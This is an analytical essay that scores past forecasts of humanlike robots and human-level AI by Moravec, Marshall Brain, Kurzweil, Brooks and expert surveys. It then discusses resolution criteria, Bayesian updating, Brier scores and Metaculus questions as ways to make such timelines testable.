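In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that the first of his robots, lizard-like machines as big as people that could do simple chores, would be finished in 2010. Nobody was selling one that year. PR2, a research robot about as tall as a person, learned to fold towels in 2010 and took about 25 minutes to fold each one.

He was right about where the market would start. He imagined a small vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, fit under the furniture and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Several companies now sell machines that do all of this. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

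Moravec expected commercial success to pay for the next steps. Robot vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaning robots with arms, and then to larger machines that tidied up, opened doors and mowed lawns. He thought the whole sequence might take until 2010. A mass market for robot vacuum cleaners did develop, but it did not by itself lead to robots that handle objects. The first widely sold vacuum cleaner with an arm, which could pick up a sock, came from the Chinese company Roborock in 2025.

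Hans Moravec's industrial forecast did better. By 2004 his company Seegrid was building vehicles that steered themselves by camera, using about as much computing power as he had predicted they would need. He had expected hundreds of thousands of workplaces to have a use for such machines within the decade, but the market grew much more slowly.

### Brain's jobs forecasts

In *Robotic Nation*, Brain predicted that automated checkouts, kiosks and similar systems would eliminate five million US retail jobs over the 15 years from 2001. Retail employment rose by about 212,000 over that period, from 16.41 million in 2001 to 16.62 million in 2016, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Retail Trade*. In 2025 it was 16.11 million.

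Machines probably did not take the five million retail jobs Brain forecast, even allowing for growth elsewhere in retail that could have hidden the losses. The US population grew by about 13% over those 15 years, and if retail employment had kept pace, it would have reached 18.6 million. It fell about 2 million short, and online shopping must account for part of that gap.

In *Robots in 2015*, Brain forecast a much faster loss of jobs. He thought stores would introduce shelf-stocking robots in 2015 and put ten million people out of work in about five years. Retail lost about 98,000 jobs between 2015 and 2019. It lost nearly 800,000 more in 2020, when the pandemic closed shops, but had regained them by 2023. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail Trade* still lists 1.83 million stock clerks and order fillers and 2.55 million cashiers in 2025. The bureau's separate monthly count of retail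 employees, *All Employees, Retail Trade*, leaves out the self-employed and was 15.48 million in November 2026.

Walmart used robots that scanned shelves for missing stock but couldn't restock them, and dropped them in 2020. In Japan, the FamilyMart chain began using robots to restock drinks in 2022, with people ready to take over remotely. Brain had thought that barcodes, radio tags and "a relatively simple computer vision system" would be enough for this job. He was closer on self-checkouts, which were common by 2015, although Costco had recently removed its machines.

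Brain expected pilots to be the first large group to lose their jobs, because they are expensive and autopilots already do much of the flying. He predicted that one airline would remove its pilots in 2015 and that competition would force the others to follow within a few years, putting the 66,000 members of the Air Line Pilots Association out of work. The union now has about 80,000 members, and US rules still require two pilots on an airliner. Brain's argument from cost overlooked the need to prove safety in rare emergencies and to win the consent of regulators and passengers, which have been bigger obstacles than the flying itself.

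He predicted that robots would have human senses and dexterity in 2025. Companies did start selling humanoids at about that time, but the robots still can't handle objects nearly as well as people, so the prediction was one of his nearer misses.

Brain's prediction of a $10,000 humanoid in 2030 may hold for the price but not for the work the robot can do. Allowing for inflation, Brain's $10,000 is about $17,500 today, and in 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid for $5,900. But Brain's robot was also supposed to mop floors, mow grass and leave bathrooms "absolutely spotless", and no humanoid on sale can do that.

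People could disagree about whether the robotic restaurant Brain predicted for 2031 already exists. CaliExpress, a burger restaurant, opened in Pasadena, California, in 2024, and its owners advertised it as fully autonomous. Machines cooked the food, but people still worked there. Brain predicted that robots would do all the cooking, cleaning and order taking, so by his standard CaliExpress doesn't count.

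### Simon, Warwick and Kurzweil

Such forecasts predate Moravec's. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI, predicted with his colleague Allen Newell that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and that one would prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast took 40 years to come true. The theorem arguably took 39, if the algebra conjecture that Argonne's program proved in 1996 counts as important. Both forecasts allowed about a quarter of the time needed. In 1965 Simon made the broader forecast that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do, which has still not come true after about 60 years.

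Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, published *March of the Machines* in 1997. According to its blurb, robots would have the brainpower of cats within five years and be more intelligent than people in 10 to 50. The 40-year range makes the second forecast hard to get wrong, but of little use for knowing when to expect such robots.

Kurzweil repeated his 2029 date in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), saying computers would by then match people in the areas where people were still better. If that includes manual work, robots have less than three years to catch up.

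In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, later asked volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions, split into about 170 statements. About 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". When Armstrong repeated the exercise for about 100 predictions for 2019, more than half of the ratings were outright "false". The gap between 86% and 42% shows how much a score depends on who does the marking. Kurzweil published both sets of predictions in 1999, so the drop from 2009 to 2019 is what one would expect if forecasts become less accurate over longer periods.

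### The sceptics' record

A sceptic's forecast fails when a machine arrives too early. In the table, "met" means that the stated date has passed without the event.

| Forecast | Made by | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Hofstadter, 1979 | Deep Blue did in 1997 | Missed |
| Computers may need 100 years to beat people at Go | Hut, 1997 | AlphaGo did in 2016 | Missed |
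| Machines as intelligent and conscious as people are well over 100 years away | Brooks, 2017 | | Not yet due, and partly too vague |
| Machines may need 20 to 50 years to read and reason as fluently as people | Marcus, 2017 | Language models can do much of this | Probably missed |
| The next big thing after deep learning arrives between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks, 2018 | Language models, which are deep learning | Partly met |
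| No driverless taxis with free choice of destination before 2032 | Brooks, 2018 | Waymo, by 2024, with remote help | Missed on a plain reading |
| No laboratory robot carries a parcel from van to hallway before 2025 | Brooks, 2018 | None had by January 2026 | Met |
| No robot gives old people several kinds of physical help before 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | None so far | Not yet due |
| No robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048 | Brooks, 2018 | | Not yet due |

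Brooks's forecast of "well over 100 years" contradicts Kurzweil's less than it appears to. The magazine had asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, but Brooks instead answered when they would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". Nobody can confirm his forecast before 2117. It could be disproved sooner, but only if people agreed that a machine was conscious, and they have no accepted test for that. Even a robot that outperformed people at every job in 2030 would not disprove the forecast as long as Brooks doubted that it was conscious.

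Others gave the same magazine distant dates. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines as capable as the brain within about a century if engineers manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries otherwise. The psychologist Gary Marcus said machines might take 20 to 50 years to read, and to reason about new situations, as fluently as people. Nine years later, language models can discuss almost any text, and AI systems have proved major theorems. They still make mistakes that no competent reader would, so the verdict is qualified with "probably".

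Brooks's predictions of January 2018 are much easier to score. He put dates on dozens of events in robotics, driverless cars and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". By mid-2026, after ruling on seven predictions before their dates, he had 19 still open.

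Few forecasters have been as open about their record as Brooks, but his "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right, because they are correct even if the event happens decades later or never. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so the prediction counts as a success, although he admits that 2027 was probably wildly optimistic. Moravec's forecasts would look much better under this rule, since "no chore robots before 2010" would have been correct.

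Some of his verdicts on his own predictions are debatable. He predicted a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning", and he counts the arrival of language models as a success, though he admits the date was lucky. But language models are a form of deep learning, so they fulfil only half of that prediction.

Driverless taxis are the clearest problem for Brooks's predictions. He did not expect a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo has offered one to anyone in San Francisco since 2024. Brooks has a separate category for cases like this, where something appears to have happened early but is not what companies had promised. He points to Waymo's remote staff and to the gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. His description is fair, but most people would call a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat driverless.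 He accepts Waymo's cars as driverless for another prediction, that no such service will cover 50 big cities before 2028, though that prediction looked safe whether or not they counted.

He can also judge his own predictions strictly. He had predicted that a conversational agent with long-term memory would be on sale by 2025, and in 2026 he marked that as too optimistic. ChatGPT had been able to store facts about its users since 2024, so the prediction might count as partly met.

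Brooks's forecasts have been most reliable on physical work. As of 2026, he knew of no laboratory robot that could find its way around a cluttered home and handle even a single step, and he thought his dates for such a robot going on sale, 2030 at a high price and 2035 at an affordable one, might be too early. In 2017 he had predicted that within 20 years most baby boomers would have robots at home to help them stay independent, but by 2026 he said he had been far too optimistic about research on robots for the elderly.

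Sceptics' predictions have been least accurate about abstract thought, where forecasters with a strong record of predicting world events also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, these forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

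### What surveys of experts predicted

Individual forecasters may be unusual, so researchers have also polled groups. Müller and Bostrom collected the earlier polls when they ran their own. In most of the later polls, respondents gave the year by which they thought human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing.

| Year | Who answered | Median answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Within 50 years, so by 2022 | Up to 50 |
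| 2006 | 123 people at an AI anniversary conference | More than 50 years, so after 2056 | Over 50 |
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general AI | 2040, for passing a Turing test | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 2040 | About 27 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
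| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |

Only the 1972 poll is old enough to score. In it, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people. On either reading, about 30% of those who gave an answer expected it within 20 years, and 60% within 50. The 20-year forecast failed in 1992, and the 50-year forecast failed in 2022 unless ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, counts as intelligent at adult human level.

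The 2006 group was far more sceptical. When asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. Opinion became more pessimistic after the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s, and then more optimistic.

In the most recent shift, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys. Such a large change in a single year suggests that the earlier answers had little basis. Sarma and colleagues also report that differences in question wording alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

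Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to 549 people, and 31% replied. At the conferences on general AI, whose participants believed in pursuing it directly, 65% replied and the median forecast was 2040. Among the 100 most cited AI authors, 29% replied and the median was 2050. The conference participants supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which helped to pull the overall median down to 2040. A few respondents named years so distant that the average was 2081.

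Those respondents also gave 2022 as the median year by which human-level AI had a 10% chance of existing. It did not exist by then, but a 10% chance that it would implies a 90% chance that it would not, so the outcome is almost no evidence of how good the forecast was.

### Studies of forecast accuracy

The best-known study of AI forecasts is by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They used the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's database of 257 statements about AI's future, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of those to a single year and compared them. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked the same as those of non-experts and as past forecasts that had failed.

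The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that the database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column about how each person arrived at a date, for example by a model or by appeal to authority. AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by profession and found that people working on general AI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. A decade later, Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding without the correction.

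The forecasts here do not fit very well with the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away, which came from the 15-to-25-year cluster. Moravec's dates ranged from 10 to 45 years ahead, Brain's 2003 date for a brain-scale home computer was 37 years ahead, and only two of the eight survey medians fall within 30 years. Moravec and Kurzweil have also kept the same dates for decades, so the remaining time has shrunk.

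Studies of technology forecasts suggest that computing is easier to predict than most fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 with a panel of judges, who found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, compared with about 80% of those in computers and communications. The higher figure applies to the kind of steady improvement in electronics that Moravec extrapolated well, and it gives little support to his dates for robots.

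In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Most old forecasts were too vague to score, and few included probabilities. He concluded that it was hard to learn from them how accurate careful long-range forecasts can be.

Forecasts also survive for reasons other than their accuracy. People quote Simon's forecasts and Hut's remark about Go because they failed so badly, while authors reprint their own successes. The forecasts in the two tables above were selected in this way, so the ten misses out of twelve are not an estimate of how often such forecasts fail. Someone who privately expected human-level robots in 2100, or saw no way to name a date, would probably not have written a book about it. The published record therefore overrepresents people with early dates and strong opinions.

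Being open about old predictions can also make a forecaster's record look worse. Much of the evidence that Moravec's predicted date slipped comes from his own 2004 note and the old essays he put on his website. If he had quietly dropped his 1974 predictions, he would seem to have predicted 2040 all along.

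## Why these timelines are hard to test

A prediction can count for or against a forecaster only if readers agree on what it was. Readers still disagree about which year Moravec named in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

### The date in *Mind Children*

Yudkowsky's invented dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, begins in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec who predicts strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". If the real Moravec had predicted that, he would have been wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had misrepresented Moravec's prediction, because the heading of Moravec's section on the subject was "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028.

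The 2010 date in the book is for hardware. Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a supercomputer would have the power "required for a humanlike computer" before 2010, and a personal computer would have it by 2030. He gave later dates for finished robots. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted his opening claim that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. Another passage describes a robot "in half a century" that reasons far better than people and sees and moves roughly as well as they do.

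Yudkowsky inferred the 2010 date by reasoning that if AI lacks only computing power, the first computer with enough power should produce the first strong AI, whatever the computer costs. That is a fair challenge to the theory, but Moravec dated his forecast differently because he thought progress depended on the machines that ordinary researchers could afford. In the preface to his 1998 book, he called his own 1978 article implausible for expecting someone to spend billions of dollars on hardware that might produce a single humanlike machine.

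The heading is also ambiguous. "Human equivalence" could refer to a machine's performance or only to its computing power, and whether the forecast counts as correct depends on which is meant. Moravec's later description suggests he meant performance. He wrote in 1998 that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years.

| Reading of the 1988 book | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
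|---|---|---|
| Strong AI as soon as a supercomputer matches the brain | About 2010 | Missed |
| A personal computer with a brain's computing power | 2028 to 2030 | Met early, in about 2016 |
| A machine that performs like a person | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Not yet due |

The book's wording supports every reading except the one that has failed.

Recent forecasts can be just as unclear. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual State of AI Report with predictions for the next twelve months, and the last of the nine in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it comes with no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and he marked two of the previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them,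 but that rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

### "5 years or it might take 30"

In 2015, Brain wrote of the first conscious machine that "it might take 5 years or it might take 30", which gives a window from 2020 to 2045. Nobody can show this forecast to be wrong before 2045, and even then "might" leaves room for argument. He may have been nearly certain the machine would arrive within the window, or he may just have been giving two examples of how long it could take.

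A very uncertain forecaster can reasonably give a wide window, but should attach probabilities to it. In 2020, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her window is much wider than Brain's but more informative, because readers can tell, for example, that she would not be very surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060.

Critics of such forecasts can also be hard to score. Yudkowsky rejects Cotra's method and expects AI sooner, but he has offered few numbers. *Biological Anchors* reports that he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, though not totally seriously.

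### The brain as an existence proof

Brain called the second intelligent species "guaranteed" because human brains already exist. He argued that a brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence, that engineers can in principle reproduce whatever a physical object does, and that people will keep trying until they succeed. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec defended the second claim by arguing that everything a brain does follows from physical law and that a computer can simulate physical law. He accepted that "brilliant people" could disagree about this.

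Many people who disagree about the dates accept that machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky counts "AGI eventually" among the few predictable facts about the future. McCarthy thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy joked they would take two Newtons and three Einsteins, an estimate that nobody can turn into a date.

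The existence of brains proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but it can't tell us when machines will reach it. Birds proved that flight was possible as well in 1500 as in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew. Marshall Brain nevertheless treated possibility as a reason to expect a conscious machine soon, writing that it "will happen soon enough because it is inevitable". If 2045 passes without one, his forecast will have failed, but a believer can still point to brains as proof that such a machine is possible and name a later year.

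Sceptics can't rely on a missed date to show that human-level robots are far off, either. Yudkowsky notes that some people said powered flight and nuclear weapons were 50 years away when they were two years away.

### Ways to explain a missed date

Moravec's date for humanlike robots depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, the price of computing, the software lag and the money researchers have to spend. If 2040 arrives without such a robot, a supporter can revise any of these and keep the theory. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a brain estimate 1,000 times higher would add about 20 years to the forecast. A longer software lag could add any number of years.

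Funding is an equally flexible explanation for missed dates. In replies to critics, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts, Moravec wrote that there were only a handful of supercomputers and nearly all of them were used to design nuclear weapons or crack codes. That explains well why AI researchers lacked computing power. But a missed date doesn't show which of a forecast's inputs was wrong, so it is weak evidence against any one of them.

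Even the margin of error in these forecasts depends on the assumed growth rate of computing power, which might be wrong. The imaginary Moravec in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. This is right if computing power doubles every year. If it doubles every 2.46 years, the rate Epoch AI found for graphics chips, the shift is about 16 years.

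Moravec expected to revise his dates. In the 1998 preface he called his timescale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". The remark is honest, but he could cite it as an excuse whether robots came later or earlier than he predicted.

Forecasters can make these timelines easier to test by publishing a number for every input, so that others can check each one separately. Moravec did this for hardware. Cotra did it for her whole model, so Alexander could trace most of her error to her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

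### The right date for the wrong reason

Human-level AI in 2028 or 2030 would make Moravec look prescient, but it would not show that the retina method or the robot route was sound. Yudkowsky similarly says that a broken argument for 2010 would not stop strong AI from arriving in 2010. Still, Christiano has argued that forecasts based on the brain's computing power compare well with the alternatives. He has a point, since critics of a method should say which other method did better.

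A better test of the retina method is the computing power needed to run the first human-level system. A figure near 10^14 instructions per second would support Moravec's estimate, while 10^11 or 10^18 would suggest that he was lucky if his date proved right. Support for the robot route would require evidence that machines learned to reason through physical experience. So far, robots have mostly relied on language models for reasoning.

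Bayes' rule shows how much a single outcome should change someone's mind. Suppose that under theory A, human-level AI follows soon after brain-scale hardware and has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Under theory B, it also requires a major discovery and has a 20% chance. The new odds on A over B equal the old odds times the probability of the outcome under A, divided by its probability under B. The odds are therefore multiplied by 2.5 (0.5 / 0.2) if human-level AI arrives by 2030 and by 0.625 (0.5 / 0.8) if it doesn't.

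| Confidence in A beforehand | If AI arrives by 2030 | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 14% |
| 50% | 71% | 38% |
| 80% | 91% | 71% |

These figures assume that either A or B is true. Someone who was 80% confident in A can reasonably still be 71% confident if the forecast date passes without human-level AI. Changing the odds on A by a factor of 20 would take four independent results that each favoured A as strongly as an arrival by that date, or seven that each counted against it as strongly as a non-arrival. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so its arrival date can provide only one such result.

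Theories are easier to test when they make more confident forecasts. If theory A gave a 95% chance that robots would reach human-level intelligence by 2030 and theory B gave 5%, either outcome would change the odds between them by a factor of 19. But if A gave 50%, and a third theory that attributed progress to companies' spending on training also gave 50%, robots reaching that level by 2030 would not help distinguish the two.

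Many current forecasts don't test the robot argument, because they are about software. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 review of recent timelines, discusses when AI could fully automate AI research or do every digital task. It gives a substantial chance that such a system will exist in 2027, but that system would not show whether Moravec's and Brain's predictions about physical work were right.

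### Moravec's own test

Moravec, unusually, stated what would count against his forecast. In 1999 he wrote that if he was wrong, people would someday find "specific animal or human skills that elude implementation in robots" even after the robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Scientists would then have to identify some fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack.

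Researchers can now give a robot roughly the computing power that Moravec estimated for a human brain, 10^14 instructions per second. One RTX 5090 provides at least half of that, and a robot that stays in a laboratory can use several. Memory is further from his estimate. At his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, a humanlike robot would need 100 terabytes, about 800 times as much as NVIDIA's Jetson Thor robot computer has. A robot could get the rest from a data centre if it can tolerate the delay.

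Robots still lack many skills, including most housework in unfamiliar homes, so on a plain reading the condition is close to being met. But Moravec set no deadline, and robots that lack a skill one year after the hardware arrives may only need more programming.

He predicted a humanlike robot ten years after brain-scale home computers, which suggests he would have allowed about that long once the hardware existed. The table adds ten years to the date when consumer hardware, measured by its 32-bit arithmetic, reaches each estimate of the brain's computing power.

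| Brain estimate, in operations per second | Consumer hardware reaches it | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) | 2016 | 2026 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 2025 | 2035 |
| 10^15 (Brain and Carlsmith) | 2034 to 2040, at $1,000 | 2044 to 2050 |

The hardware argument fails under Moravec's 1988 estimate, because the predicted date has passed and robots still lack the predicted skills. Under his 1998 estimate, robots have nine more years, so that version of the argument can't be judged yet.

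The easiest way to keep a forecast from failing is to raise the estimate of the brain's computing power. A more convincing defence is that robots lack knowledge. Moravec told his critics that intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" (a teraop is 10^12 operations per second). The shortage of recordings of people handling things supports this defence. If it is right, computers may still be able to do everything brains do, as Moravec believed, but falling hardware prices would be a poor guide to when robots will acquire manual skills. Forecasters would do better to track the supply of recordings.

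It is harder to blame the robot's body, because Moravec thought its arms were already adequate. He predicted that robots with a lizard's computing power would take out the rubbish, and robots now carry hundreds of times as much. A defender could reply that lizards don't do this chore, so it may need a more capable brain. That's reasonable, but then the comparison with animals can't predict which chores robots will master at each stage.

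### Criteria, steps and scores

Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. They have to define the event, set a deadline, specify what evidence is acceptable and name someone to settle disputes. Without them, forecasters and critics can each choose the reading that suits them afterwards.

A forecast with dated intermediate steps can be tested before its final date. Moravec's steps included small home vacuum robots by 2005 and general-purpose robots by 2010. Readers could therefore see by 2010, three decades before his final date of 2040, that progress on robots that handle objects was behind schedule.

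Short-term forecasts about current systems can be checked even sooner. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% accuracy in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results on such tests exceeded most of the panel's near-term expectations.

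A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

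*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a forecast that can already be scored. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came within a year, so the forecast's Brier score is (1 − 0.6)^2, or 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored, but it ignores how early the solution came. If forecasters had given a probability for every year, those who expected a solution in the 2030s would have scored worse.

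One good score can be luck, so a forecaster should be judged on calibration, which means that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many settled forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting does not have them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but no one can yet check whether they are as good at forecasting as far ahead as 2040.

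### Brain's restaurant as a question

In *Robotic Nation*, Brain predicted that the "first completely robotic fast food restaurant" would open in 2031, that its flaws would be fixed by 2035, and that most restaurants would be completely robotic by 2040. The 2031 prediction could become this question: "Before 1 January 2032, will a fast-food restaurant in the United States serve the public for 30 days in a row with robots doing all the routine work?" The question would also need rules for what counts under its terms, such as "routine work."

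| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | Cooks hot meals on site, has seats and a public toilet, and serves at least 200 customers a day |
| Routine work | Taking orders, cooking, serving, and cleaning the kitchen, tables and toilets |
| People allowed | Customers, delivery drivers, inspectors, managers at head office, and repair staff for up to ten hours in the 30 days |
| Remote help | Staff elsewhere may stop a machine but not steer it or choose its next action |
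| Evidence | Continuous video and staffing records, which an outside inspector has checked |
| Disputes | A majority of three judges, whom the forecasters name in advance |
| No adequate evidence by 1 July 2032 | The answer is no |

The rules exclude vending machines and restaurants where machines cook but people clean, and they keep Brain's exception for senior managers. They do not require humanoid robots, because a restaurant full of fixed robot arms would still be completely robotic. Brain's prediction that humanoids would do the work has to be tested with a separate question.

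A company might run one restaurant at a loss for a month to win the title, so Brain's later dates matter more. For 2040, inspectors could visit 500 randomly chosen US restaurants, and Brain would be right if more than half met the same rules. For 2035, forecasters would first have to agree on what "rough edges" means, perhaps more than one repair visit a week.

Robot sales are easier to check than robot intelligence, but they don't show whether a robot can do a particular task, such as cleaning a toilet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031 if production trends continued, though it treats this as much more speculative than its figures for drones and wheeled robots.

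Even if the restaurant prediction clearly came true, that would test only Brain's forecast about jobs. To test his claim about brain-scale computers, someone would also have to record how much computing power the robots used.

### Questions with and without robots

The forecasting site Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI, and only one of them requires a robot. The other dates from January 2020 and originally asked about "Artificial General Intelligence", a target Metaculus now calls "weakly general AI". The table gives the early wording of the 2020 question's requirements, from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The robot question's requirements come from a copy on a prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

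| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a text-based Turing test | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and a good score on a school maths exam | An average of 90% across many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Other mental skills | Learns a difficult Atari game | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
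| Physical skill | None | Assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median forecast, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Median forecast, October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The October 2025 medians come from the question page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), and the June 2026 medians come from Metaculus. Between those months, the gap between the two questions' median dates shrank from more than five and a half years to just over three. The gap reflects the general question's harder mental tests as well as its robotics requirement, so it doesn't show how much extra time forecasters expect robotics to take. To isolate that, Metaculus would need two questions that differed only in the robotics requirement.

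The robot test is also fairly weak because it requires only one successful assembly. A robot that failed nine times out of ten could pass, but a restaurant would need its machines to succeed nearly every time. The rules also accept a "confident credible statement" from the developer, so a company could settle the question without a public demonstration.

Strict criteria can also fail a system for reasons other than its answers. The early wording of the question that didn't require a robot allowed fewer than ten copies of the maths exam in the system's training data. Chatbots trained on much of the public web have probably seen more, so one could answer every exam question correctly and still not meet the criteria.

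In a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, users put the chance that the robot question is too easy at 76%. The market's creator will decide the result by whether they feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which brings back the vagueness that the Metaculus criteria were meant to remove.

A forecasting question that doesn't require a robot can still set a higher standard than one that does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI has to beat a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lee adds that it must cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert expected this by 2050, about 20 years after the Metaculus date for a system that can build a model car. Different people answered the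 two questions, and the standards are also very different. The institute's question depends on when more than half of its panel agree that AGI exists, so respondents have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

### Using forecasts that nobody can test yet

Decisions often can't wait for well-tested forecasts. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend using forecasts to choose which futures to plan for and deciding in advance which events should prompt a change of plan. One example they give of such an event is an AI system independently completing software projects that take several weeks.

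There is a good case for taking Moravec and Brain seriously even if their dates are only rough. A government can consider how it would support people who lost their jobs without knowing whether robots will replace cleaners in 2035 or 2060. Rough dates are less useful for decisions that depend on timing. A hotel chain that stopped hiring cleaners because Brain forecast robots for 2030 would need the robots to arrive close to that date.

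Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. For example, a forecaster might estimate how many cleaners a city will employ five years from now if it subsidises cleaning robots. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether the action caused the outcome. Cities that subsidise robots might already be short of cleaners, and employment there could fall for that reason.

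The same approach would work for robots, using events that planners can observe. A government could review its plans when a robot cleans 100 unfamiliar bathrooms in a row without help, and again when the service costs less than a cleaner's wage. It would not need to decide how many operations per second a brain performs.
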